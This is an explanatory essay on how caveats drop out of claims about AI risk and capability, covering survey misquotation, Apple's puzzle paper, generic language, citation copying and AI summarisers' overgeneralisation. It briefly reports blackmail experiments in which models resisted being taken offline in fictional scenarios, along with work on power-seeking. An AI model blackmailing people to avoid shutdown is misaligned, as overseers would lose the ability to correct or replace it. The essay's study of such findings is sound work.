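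In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign about the harms of technology, told audiences that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because we can't control AI. They were attributing the answers of 162 researchers to the whole profession, and they left out disempowerment, which the question also covered. The same month, they and the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in the *New York Times* that "over 700 top academics and researchers" had been asked about future AI risk, and that half had put the chance of human extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. This included disempowerment but implied that more than 700 people had answered the question.

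AI Impacts had also asked another subset how likely future AI was to cause extinction or similar disempowerment for any reason. The median answer was 5%. This should have been at least as high as the answer about losing control, since losing control of AI is one way AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts noted the inconsistency and suggested that it could be due to chance, or to people finding a more detailed story more believable.

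*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a larger survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in 2023. The two medians were again 5% and 10%, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the difference. The larger sample also addresses the complaint that the 10% came from too few people, but the complaint about who chose to reply still applies because the response rate was still only about 15%. If mentioning loss of control can double the median, anyone who quotes one of these numbers should probably quote the question with it.

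### Puzzles, and whether models can reason

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) shows how a finding that AI models fail can lose its conditions. Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues tested "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of working before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

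Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models, or better, on the easiest versions of the puzzles, and reasoning models did better on those of medium difficulty. Both kinds failed completely on the hardest. As the puzzles approached that level of difficulty, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledged that their puzzles were a "narrow slice" of reasoning tasks.

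Within days, Ruben Hassid, who writes about AI tools, announced in a widely shared post that Apple had "just proved" that these models "don't actually reason at all". The *Guardian* reported in its headline that "advanced AI" suffers a "complete accuracy collapse" on complex problems, though the experiments used only four puzzles. Gary Marcus phrased the title of his post as a question, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, and pointed out that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. As with the university press releases, some of the exaggeration began at the source, since the paper's title suggests more than its puzzles could establish.

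The most quoted reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), listed an AI model as its first author and Alex Lawsen as its second. It raised three objections:

- The solution to a Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. Fifteen discs need 32,767, and a model that had to write them all out would run out of space.
- Some versions of another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution, so the models couldn't have passed.
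- When asked for a short program that would print the moves, models succeeded with 15 discs.

The second objection identifies a real mistake in the test. But the first two can't explain all the failures, because models also failed with ten discs, which need only 1,023 moves, and at river crossings that did have solutions. The third shows that a model, like most programmers, can know a method without being able to carry it out by hand for thousands of steps.

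Many supporters of AI then overstated the reply by sharing it as a refutation of Apple's paper, and Lawsen had to explain that it had begun as a joke and contained errors. The original finding still supports the modest but useful claim that certain models from early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out long procedures step by step without tools. Anyone who still cites it to show that AI can't reason has to explain how a model helped to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the following year.

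### Findings that outlive the models

Samuel Bowman described this problem in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), three years before Apple's paper. He argued that researchers who study language models often make them sound weaker than they are, partly to resist hype. One way they do this is by citing an old model's failure as if it applied to current models.

His main example was a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added distracting sentences to reading-comprehension passages. The average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. The result was sound for those systems, but researchers kept citing it as evidence that language technology doesn't really understand text, even after newer models had become much harder to distract.

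Bowman thought this was dangerous as well as inaccurate. If researchers keep telling the public that AI can't do things it already does, people will be badly prepared for the harm capable systems could cause, and less likely to believe those researchers about real weaknesses.

Results go out of date in different ways. Once a model has been shown to do a task, that remains good evidence that AI can do it, but a finding that models can't do a task may last only until the next release. Findings about behaviour, such as the blackmail rates, can change in either direction as developers alter how they train their models. Survey results show what respondents believed in a particular year.

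A benchmark can also become too easy for the models it measures. In April 2026, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the models. By November METR had added harder ones. The 110 minutes that Kwa and colleagues reported for o3 still describes o3 fairly, but it understates the limit of today's AI by a factor of more than 20.

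The table compares short versions of these findings with the originals.

| Year | Source | Finding | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Harari, Harris and Raskin | 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment | "over 700 top academics and researchers" | Subject (162 answered) |
| Undated | Cappelen and colleagues | 36% on a nuclear-scale catastrophe | "AI researchers" | Subject |
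| 2025 | TechCrunch, May | Blackmail tests | "when engineers try to take it offline" | Conditions (fictional engineer) |
| 2025 | BBC | Blackmail tests | "if told it will be removed" | Conditions (fictional company) |
| 2025 | Hassid | Apple's puzzles | "don't actually reason at all" | Quantity, evidential status |
| 2026 | Coast FM | Time horizon | "getting twice as good" | Subject |
| 2026 | Cotra | Time horizon | "around half the time" | None |
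| 2026 | Faisal, headline | Time horizon | "a Week's Worth of Human Work" | Conditions (success rate, kind of task) |
| 2026 | Naam, title | Time horizon | "Wrong" | Subject (benchmarks, not everyday work) |

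## Why do the conditions drop out?

The conditions probably drop out for several reasons at once, and researchers have tested only some of them. A good explanation should fit the traced claims, including the restatements that kept their conditions. Several popular explanations don't fit these claims very well.

### Names that suggest more than the definition

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers named parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts would do. He called these names "wishful mnemonics". Someone who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND", he wrote, is "merely begging the question". He advised calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

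Alexander Turner, who led the 2021 work on optimal behaviour, made a similar complaint about AI safety in *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024). Turner's list of misleading terms includes "optimal" and "power-seeking", which are also used to describe Turner's own theorem. Another is "reward", which sounds like something a system wants. In training, reward is a signal that determines how the system changes, and Turner thinks the resulting system probably won't try to maximise it. Turner estimates losing about 3,000 hours to such "word games".

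Turner added that a lot of the case for AI accident risk comes down to word games too. Commenters mostly agreed that the terms were suggestive but disputed the claim about accident risk, and Turner replied that the essay wasn't meant to support it. One commenter suggested replacing "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" and checking whether an argument still worked. The commenter thought an argument by Ajeya Cotra passed this test, but Turner thought it depended heavily on the word "reward". Another said they used "expectation" to mean just a weighted average, and didn't want to have to prove this every time.

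These are anecdotes from people who know the field well. Neither McDermott nor Turner tested the explanation, which researchers could do by giving two groups the same definition under different names and asking each group what follows from it.

"Orthogonal" is the best example of a misleading name among the traced claims, because statisticians also use the word to mean "uncorrelated". Omohundro's "drives" may suggest an urge inside the machine, but people who misread his claim mostly drop the word "unless", which has nothing to do with the name. "Instrumental convergence" is harder to explain this way, because the phrase suggests almost nothing to a newcomer, yet writers still changed "a wide range of" goals to "any". People also dropped the word "hypothesis" from "the scaling hypothesis", though that caveat was part of the name.

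### Five words

The most obvious possible cause is that claims get shortened as they spread. In *You Get About Five Words* (2019), Ray Arnold argued that the more people you want to coordinate, the less you can tell them. He wrote that you can speak millions of words a year to one colleague, and that you might get ten people to read a few books or a thousand to read one blog post. If you want to coordinate thousands, he wrote, "You have about five words."

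Arnold later explained that the motivating example was the slogan that effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, was "talent constrained". Many reasonably talented people took this to be about them.

Arnold's post is itself a conditional claim. Arnold opens it by warning that all its numbers are made up, and asks readers to take it "seriously but not literally". In February 2026, a reply called *You get about how many words exactly* asked why the number should be five, and whether "about" allowed for a factor of two or a hundred. It also pointed out that Arnold's justifications get weaker as the number of people grows, and that the last is "basically an assertion".

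Even a limit of exactly five words wouldn't explain why claims get stronger, since changing "could" to "will" saves no words. Yudkowsky's five-word summary of orthogonality, "AIs are not automatically nice", claims no more than Bostrom did, while "Scale is all you need", also five words, claims far more than Gwern did. A commenter under Arnold's post offered "Default AI destroys all value", which is alarming but keeps a condition in the word "Default".

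Shortening works better as an explanation when a condition takes a whole sentence to state. A slogan has no room for the range of models that Kaplan and colleagues tested, or for Bostrom's remarks about rivals. There is also some evidence that shorter parts of a paper sound more certain. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to rate how strongly papers expressed their main result. In some fields, the model usually rated the wording in the abstract as stronger than the wording in the discussion section. The study used one model and a small set of journals from a single publisher, but Bostrom's and Armstrong's abstracts fit the pattern.

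### Sentences without a "some"

"AI seeks power" doesn't specify whether some, most or all AI systems do. Linguists call such sentences generics. Generics are easy to accept, and they are hard to refute because a few exceptions don't make them false.

*Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (Clelland and Haigh, 2025) describes experiments about imaginary creatures called lorches. People often accepted the sentence "Lorches have purple feathers" even when fewer than half of all lorches had them. But when people were given only the sentence, they inferred that over 90% did. Similarly, a writer who has seen a few models seek power in a few tests may sincerely write "AI seeks power", and readers may take this to be true of nearly all AI.

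Jasmine DeJesus and colleagues (2019) found at least one generic statement in the title, highlights or abstract of 89% of 1,149 psychology articles. They also showed people different versions of the same finding, such as the generic "group discussion improves lie detection", the same sentence with "improved", and a version that began with "Some". Overall, people rated the generic versions as more important, but they rated them as more conclusive and more widely applicable in only some of the experiments. In four of the experiments, changing the tense made no difference to how important a finding seemed. It did make a difference when people saw both versions and had to choose between them.

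Clelland and Haigh ran a similar test on 101 adults with 18 real health headlines, such as "Online therapy helps teens recover from chronic fatigue syndrome". When the headlines were generic, people estimated on average that the treatment would help 54% of the group. Adding "some" reduced this estimate to 50% and the average rating of importance from 5.43 to 5.27 on a scale from 0 to 7. Changing "helps" to "helped" had no significant effect on either.

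So generics affect readers, but not by much. The result on tense also makes an earlier example look less serious, since TechCrunch's headline that a model "turns to blackmail" might have left much the same impression with "turned".

Experts and the public may also read the same generic differently. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people to rate findings from psychology and medicine on five-point scales. Psychologists rated the generic versions about a third of a point less broadly applicable than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them about half a point less. Researchers from other fields didn't differ significantly from laypeople. When an AI researcher writes "AI seeks power" for colleagues, other readers may therefore take the claim more broadly than colleagues would, although nobody has tested this with claims about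 AI.

Generics can explain at most some of the losses in the traced claims. Sentences with "regardless", "whatever" or "all" are not generics, and a writer who chooses one of these words makes a stronger claim than a generic would. A missing "some" also doesn't explain how "likely" became "will".

### Citing a citation

Authors who take a claim from someone else's summary can drop a condition they never saw. In *Read Before You Cite!* (2003), Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury tried to use misprints to estimate how common this is. Of about 4,300 citations of a famous physics paper, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Dozens of people are unlikely to make the same typing error independently, so most of them presumably copied it from another paper's list of references.

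If the only people who consulted the original were those who made a new misprint, the share of readers would be 45/196, or about 23%. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated about 20% with their full model.

People also drop some of this number's conditions when they repeat it as "80% of scientists don't read the papers they cite". Someone can read a paper carefully and still copy its details from another bibliography to save typing. The method also assumes that people who copied a misprint read the papers they cited as often as people who copied a correct reference. The result is good evidence that authors copy references, but much weaker evidence about what they read.

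The telephone effect that Chen and colleagues measured is consistent with this explanation, but it is small. Among the traced claims, the clearest candidate is a footnote in which Cappelen and colleagues cited Stanford's AI Index for someone else's survey and misdescribed its respondents. The error fits the explanation, but one footnote can't show that citing the survey indirectly caused it.

Turner and colleagues quote Bostrom with the wrong date, and that error could be a useful marker for anyone repeating the misprint study in AI safety. If later papers repeat the quotation with the same wrong date, some of their authors probably copied it.

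Even writers who have read the original can drop its qualifiers. Müller and Cannon quoted Bostrom's thesis in full and explained its qualifier, then criticised a version without it.

### Moving between a weak claim and a strong one

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone asserts a bold claim, defends a similar-sounding but more modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold claim once the critic leaves. The name comes from medieval castles, which often had a motte (a mound with a strong tower) and a bailey (the more pleasant but less defensible land below).

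A speaker could do this with orthogonality by saying that a superintelligence's goals will be arbitrary, retreating to "could in principle" when questioned, and later predicting arbitrary goals again. The three readings in the 2022 forum post on orthogonality show how easily someone could do this, perhaps without noticing.

But the traced restatements include no clear case of a proponent doing this. A single quotation can't show it, since the same person has to use both versions. Thornley's reply to complaints about the title *There are no coherence theorems* is a partial example, since it defended only the post's argument. Critics can make the opposite move by describing the modest claim accurately and then refuting the bold one. Heylighen came close by using an accurate version of orthogonality and a much stronger one in the same paper.

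A group can also seem to change its claim when none of its members has. If one person argues that unfriendly AI is possible and another that it is almost certain, a critic who has spoken to both may feel that "AI safety people" keep changing their claim. Finding out how often individuals change their claims would require following the same people through several arguments.

### Theorems that few people read in full

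When a claim is hard to understand, people may have to rely on the paper's title. One critic of Turner and colleagues' theorems about power estimated that readers need about 20 formal definitions, many of which build on one another, to understand what the theorems prove. Readers who don't have a few days to work through them will probably remember the phrase "seek power" from the title.

The title "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power" still includes two of the paper's conditions. "Optimal Policies" limits the claim to agents that always act in the best possible way for their goal, and "Tend To" allows for exceptions. People who copied the title exactly would lose less than people who paraphrased it as "AI systems seek power", which drops both conditions.

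Difficulty also doesn't explain the contrast with mathematics. Many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis are far harder to understand than anything in Bostrom's paper, but mathematicians kept the "if". They had strong reasons to, because another mathematician might use the result in a proof and be embarrassed if the condition turned out to be missing. Bostrom's thesis requires no mathematics, yet people dropped its conditions. This suggests that who restates a claim, and what they want to do with it, may matter more than how hard the claim is.

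### Who gains from a stronger claim?

A bolder claim could help authors get citations, journalists attract readers, companies attract investors, and advocates and critics win arguments. Clelland and Haigh suggest that journalists may care more about appeal and less about precision than researchers do. However, their experiment tested how readers interpret headlines, not why journalists write them.

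Among the studies described earlier, the best evidence that incentives are a cause comes from the university press releases that Sumner's team studied. Universities benefit from publicity, and the exaggerations often appeared in their releases before they reached the news. But press officers could also exaggerate by accident while trying to make a paper easier to understand, and none of the studies tested how changing the incentives affected the caveats.

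If incentives were the main cause, people would mostly change claims in the direction that helps them. Some of the traced claims fit this prediction. Altman runs a company that needs enormous investment, and wrote that "arbitrary amounts of money" would buy predictable gains. Marcus remembered his earlier criticism of scaling as bolder than it had been.

Other cases don't fit this explanation. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has one of the mildest versions of instrumental convergence, although the book's title makes a very strong claim. METR's staff publicly corrected people who read too much into their best-known chart. Clark and Heylighen strengthened Bostrom's claim in the same way, although they took opposite sides on AI risk.

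Incentives are also too easy to find afterwards. When a company reports that its own model tried blackmail, one observer will attribute the report to honesty, another to a desire to make the product look powerful, and a third to a campaign for regulation. Because incentives can explain a company's boasts as well as its warnings, an explanation based on them needs more evidence than the fact that it fits.

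### Authors who play down their own qualifications

Sometimes the author encourages readers to forget the conditions. The clearest example is Bostrom's instruction that his qualifications "should not obscure the main idea." He meant minor exceptions, such as a mind that wants to be stupid, and it was reasonable to ask readers not to dwell on those. But "in principle" is also a qualification, and the thesis depends on it. A hurried reader may not notice which qualifications he meant.

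Other authors put important limits where few people look. Kaplan and colleagues listed theirs in an appendix, and Yudkowsky admitted in a footnote that his essay on coherence contained no real coherence theorem.

We can check this explanation more directly than most of the others, because the strong claim and its caveat are both in the original. It also explains why some strong versions appeared so early, since Bostrom's 2012 abstract already contained the words "will pursue". But the explanation doesn't show what later readers would have written if he had been more careful. Omohundro put "unless explicitly counteracted" beside his main claim, and some people still left it out.

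### Language models as summarisers

People increasingly ask chatbots to summarise research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested whether these summaries claim more than the originals. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. Of these, 4,300 covered abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 covered full medical articles.

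Two experts classified the conclusions of each text as "restricted" or "generalized". They counted a conclusion as generalized if it did any of the following:

- It used a generic, for example by saying that a treatment works without saying for how many patients.
- It described a result in the present tense. One abstract said that a procedure "was safe", and DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option".
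- It recommended an action. One abstract said that its results supported the use of the Mediterranean diet, and Claude's summary said that the diet "should be considered".

A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, classified 100 of them. Agreement was high, from 0.79 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The table covers 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had generalized conclusions. It shows how many summaries had such conclusions after a plain request and after a request that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

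| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made things worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the request may have worked like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. They also tried only one wording, so the result doesn't show that every request for accuracy backfires.

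Newer models mostly did worse than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee think training may be responsible, because people who rate a model's answers may prefer confident ones. Developers would then be rewarding confidence when they train the model. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception among the newer models, with 41 generalized summaries, and none of the three Claude models produced summaries that differed significantly from the original abstracts.

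Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three models' summaries of 100 medical articles with experts' summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries weren't significantly more general than the articles, but the odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. These experts were writing for other experts, so the comparison doesn't show that chatbots are worse than journalists or press officers.

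The paper slightly overstates this result by describing the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalizations. That figure is a ratio of odds, and odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When something is common, a ratio of odds is much larger than a ratio of probabilities. The paper similarly reports that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain generalized conclusions. But 20% of the medical abstracts already had them, so the highest possible ratio of probabilities is five. LLaMA's summaries had them 89% of the time, which is about four and a half times as often.

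The experts' classification also treats some harmless changes as overgeneralizations. In one, "was associated" became "is associated", a kind of change that hardly affected Clelland and Haigh's readers. Other examples are more worrying. One abstract reported that a diabetes drug at two doses improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks, compared with a placebo, in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA's summary described the drug as an effective and safe option for such patients.

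The test would miss many of the caveats lost from AI safety claims. Bostrom's thesis is already a generic claim in the present tense, so the test would give the same classification to an accurate summary and to one that changed "could in principle" to "will".

### Rewriting the same text again and again

Small changes could add up if one model summarises another model's summary. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tested this by asking models to rephrase a news article while keeping its full meaning, then rephrase the result, and so on. Across 30 articles, the texts quickly became less similar to the originals in both wording and meaning. They drifted most slowly when Llama worked alone and fastest when a chain combined Llama, Mistral and Gemma, particularly after 100 rounds.

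Very few claims are rewritten 100 times in practice, and the similarity measures did not track whether the texts became more certain. Losing a single "may" could make a claim more certain while barely affecting its similarity score, and a text could change a lot without losing any caveats.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) is about how language models distort certainty when they rewrite text. That distortion is closer to dropping a word like "could" than to dropping a condition.

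### Do newer models still do this?

Some of the strongest models of late 2026 probably drop conditions when they summarize research, but nobody seems to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's test on them. The papers published this year mostly measure something else.

In the 2026 study by Peters and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 both rated scientific findings as more widely applicable and more credible than laypeople did. Asked how best to report a result, ChatGPT-5 chose the plain generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", 52% of the time. Among people, 6% chose it and 64% preferred "This study suggests that". DeepSeek shared that preference 56% of the time. The experiment tested how models judge sentences, so a model that prefers an unqualified sentence on a questionnaire might still write a careful summary.

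*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested four models on questions about research into microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no distortions in 75 answers, while two smaller models made a few. But all four left out information that the experts had included, and the larger models left out more than the smaller ones. An answer that leaves out a condition can mislead even if everything it states is true.

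Hedges don't always disappear. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos with machine-made summaries. The summaries had fewer conversational hedges, but formal hedges increased slightly. This may partly reflect the difference between speech and writing, since people hesitate aloud for reasons that have little to do with how sure they are.

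Language models may also be changing how researchers write. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after the arrival of large language models. The use of words such as "may", "might" and "suggest" fell 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while words such as "prove" and "show" were about as common as before. *SciZoom* argues that a change in research norms would also have made assertive words more common, so the pattern is consistent with language models removing expressions of doubt. This argument is suggestive at best, because researchers could be using "may" less for other reasons, and the comparison doesn't identify which abstracts a model helped to write.

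The 2025 results shouldn't be applied to today's models without a new test. But greater capability is not a reason to assume the problem has gone away, since the more capable models in that study mostly did worse.

Language models can't have started most of the losses in the traced claims. Armstrong wrote "independent of each other" in 2013, and Müller and Cannon's paper came out in 2021, both before ChatGPT. Models trained on such texts could now spread the stronger versions, but none of these experiments tested that.

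### Which causes have evidence behind them?

The best-supported explanation is that people repeat an existing short, bold version of the claim. The press-release study found this pattern across hundreds of health stories, and the abstracts by Bostrom and Armstrong show that bold versions were available from the start in AI safety. Neither proves cause and effect, but this explanation requires no assumptions about motives.

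Experiments have also found that generic statements make findings seem slightly broader, and that many language models from 2023 to 2025 broadened conclusions when summarising research. Copying references is also common, but it is unclear how many conditions disappear that way.

Misleading names, difficulty, incentives and shifting between readings all remain plausible explanations. Each fits some of the traced claims, but so far people have mostly supported them by choosing examples that fit. A single general cause would also be expected to produce similar losses in every claim, but the losses differed. Restatements of instrumental convergence mostly changed "a wide range" to "any", while restatements about utility and scaling more often dropped whole conditions. The causes may therefore differ between claims.

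## Which practices keep a conditional claim conditional?

Printing a number beside a word such as "likely" is the practice with the best evidence, and one of the simplest. An explicit caveat also makes readers more cautious and doesn't seem to bore them, but many journalists leave it out. Most of the other practices that researchers and forum writers have proposed or adopted are supported by arguments and single examples, which are weaker evidence than randomised experiments. The experiments used claims about health, climate, unemployment and foreign affairs, so applying their results to AI safety takes some guesswork.

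### Numbers beside the words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability above 66%, "very likely" above 90% and "virtually certain" above 99%, with matching terms for unlikely events. Every report includes a table of these meanings.

Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested whether the public understands these words as the IPCC intends. They collected nearly 11,000 responses in 24 countries. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. One sentence said that heat waves and heavy rain would "very likely" become more frequent. According to Fordham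 University, where Budescu works, most readers took this to mean a probability of around 70%.

In a study by Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), some participants had a link to a table of what the probability phrases mean, and others saw the number in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". *Verbal probabilities* reports that readings matched the official meaning 27% of the time with the link and 40% with the printed number. Participants with the link clicked it only about one time in eight.

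Wintle and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with 924 people, using sentences from US intelligence reports. One group saw only the words. A second group could find the official meaning in a table behind a link, a third could see it in a pop-up by moving the mouse over the phrase, and a fourth saw it in brackets right after the phrase.

Wintle and colleagues asked participants for the lowest and highest probability they thought the writer could mean, then measured how far this range overlapped with the official one. For example, "very unlikely" officially means 5% to 20%. If a reader answered 1% to 15%, the two ranges together cover 19 percentage points and share 10 of them, so the overlap is 53%. The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only the words and 66% for people who saw the brackets. The table and the pop-up helped much less. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded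 linguistic probability schemes* describes another experiment, with 1,202 people and NATO's probability terms. Words with numbers, or numbers alone, again did better than words alone.

The table, the pop-up and the brackets all contained the same information, but only some of them made readers look for it. This is a reason to doubt that a caveat in an appendix, where Kaplan and colleagues put the limits of their scaling laws, does much good. But a printed probability is easy to test, and some participants may simply have copied the number in front of them. Nobody asked them to retell the sentence to someone else, and conditions tend to disappear in retelling.

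Another approach is to redefine probability words to fit how people already use them. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes new definitions based on American participants' answers. About 40% of British and Australian participants' readings matched these definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Budescu recommended changing the definitions and always printing the numbers with the words. Writers with good enough evidence could then give a narrower range than the standard one, such as "likely (65%–75%)".

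Writers can put a number next to a word like "likely" in their own new claims, but this doesn't help someone who is citing an old claim that lacks one. Bostrom wrote that many intelligent agents are "likely" to pursue certain instrumental goals and never said how likely, so a writer who cited him and added "(over 66%)" would be making up the number.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Scientists and journalists often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

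Across the four experiments, giving a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, while the sentence reduced it by 0.55. The range hardly affected trust in the people who had produced the number, but the sentence reduced that trust by 0.21.

Some loss of trust is reasonable when a number is uncertain. The sentence was also less informative than the range, because someone who learns only that a figure could be higher or lower can't tell whether it might be wrong by a thousand people or a million. In one experiment, participants who saw just the word "estimated" before the number trusted it as much as people who saw it without the word. But they also thought it was just as certain, so they apparently didn't register the hedge.

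The team also ran an experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real article about unemployment. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" made the unemployment figure seem slightly less certain, but it didn't significantly reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. These readers had volunteered for a survey and mostly trusted the statisticians already, so a more suspicious audience might react differently. Other studies have had mixed results. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes one in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number.

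For AI, ranges are most useful for measurements such as METR's time horizons. They can't replace "could in principle" in the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis isn't an estimate.

### Caveats that readers notice and journalists drop

A condition that doesn't fit into a number can be stated in its own sentence. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) asked 164 people to read short news stories based on real press releases. One was about an experiment in which testosterone made people worse at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Some versions ended with a general caveat that the scientists wanted more research before generalising. Others also gave a specific reason, that the task was simple and missed other parts of the skill.

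The general caveat lowered readers' ratings of the researchers' confidence by about 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the specific one by about 19. Neither caveat changed ratings of how interesting the stories were by even half a point. In a follow-up, readers found the stories just as easy to understand.

Bott and colleagues then tried caveats that made no sense. One began "One caveat to the findings" and continued with a fact about brain activity that didn't limit the findings. Ratings of confidence still fell by about six points. They conclude that writers should include a caveat even if most readers won't understand it. But the result also suggests that readers respond partly to cautious wording, whatever it says. Lower confidence isn't enough for a conditional claim, because a reader who feels less sure about "AI seeks power" still doesn't know which systems it applies to.

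Bott and colleagues tested whether caveats make editors less likely to choose a story by asking 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom to judge 16 press releases. Neither caveats nor softer headlines significantly affected which releases the students considered newsworthy. Of the 323 reasons they gave for their decisions about releases with caveats, only 17 mentioned the caveat or the need for more research, though all 17 were reasons for rejecting the story.

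Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested what happens with real journalists. Nine UK press offices sent them 312 press releases on health research shortly before publication, and they randomly assigned each release to one of four groups:

- *Matched wording*: they suggested changes to the headline and main claim to fit the evidence. A release about an observational study would say that wine "may" increase the risk of cancer, while one about an experiment could state the effect directly.
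- *Explicit statement*: they added a sentence on what the study could establish, for example that an observational study can't show that wine caused the extra risk.
- *Both changes*.
- *Control*: they suggested a harmless change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

Press officers were free to reject any suggestion. When the researchers had tried to adjust a release's wording, 56% of the resulting news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% when they hadn't. About 15% of news stories included an explicit statement when the researchers had suggested one, compared with 10% when they hadn't, but this difference was not statistically significant.

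These differences are hard to interpret because the groups ended up with similar press releases. In the published releases, 91% of main claims from the groups with suggested wording matched the evidence, compared with 82% from the other groups. Many press officers were already writing cautiously before the researchers suggested anything, and others turned the suggestions down. Press officers may have become more careful because of earlier research. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that exaggerated causal claims fell after the study by Sumner's team was published, but cautions that natural fluctuation could explain the fall.

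Adams and colleagues therefore also compared releases by their wording when journalists received them. For observational studies, the main claim was cautious in 64% of news stories when the release's main claim was cautious, compared with 34% when it wasn't. When the release explained whether the study could show cause and effect, about 20% of stories did too, and almost none did otherwise. This comparison wasn't randomised, so something else about the cautious releases could explain the differences.

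Even so, when a release included an explicit statement, four out of five stories left it out. Stories kept a cautious main claim much more often, although some journalists would have written cautiously anyway. This is some evidence for putting the most important condition in the claim itself. There was no sign that either change reduced news coverage.

### Conditions in titles, notes and premises

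People copy titles more often than anything else in a paper, so a title is a good place for a condition. METR, for example, added the word "Software" to the title of its paper on time horizons. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* tested models on puzzles and could have mentioned them in its title.

A title has room for only one or two conditions. Simons and colleagues (2017), in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, propose that every empirical psychology paper state which people and situations its findings should apply to, and why. They argue that without such a statement, readers are left to assume "the broadest possible generalizations". FORRT's glossary entry of the same name adds that if authors don't list a condition, readers can assume the authors don't expect it to matter. Under this rule, authors who leave out a limit can't easily blame readers for ignoring it.

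For Anthropic's blackmail experiments, such a statement might say that the results apply to the 16 models tested, in an invented company, when a model has few options besides failure and harm. It might add that Lynch and colleagues expect some bad behaviour in other contrived scenarios, but have no basis for predicting rates in ordinary use. They published most of these limits. Collecting them in a standard place would make them easier for a journalist to find, though the IPCC experiments suggest that many people wouldn't look.

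Writers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum often begin a post with an "epistemic status", a note on how sure they are and why. Arnold's warning that all the numbers in the "five words" post were made up serves the same purpose. These notes take almost no effort to write and help anyone who reads from the top. But they come before the claim and are separate from it, so anyone who quotes only "You have about five words" omits the warning.

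Writers can number the premises of a longer argument and give each a probability, as Carlsmith did for existential risk from AI. Critics can then say which premise they think is wrong, and readers can see that the conclusion depends on all of them. But the final number looks more precise than it is. In a six-premise argument like Carlsmith's, raising each probability from 80% to 90% roughly doubles the result, from 26% to 53%, and few people could confidently choose between 80% and 90% for a premise about 2070.

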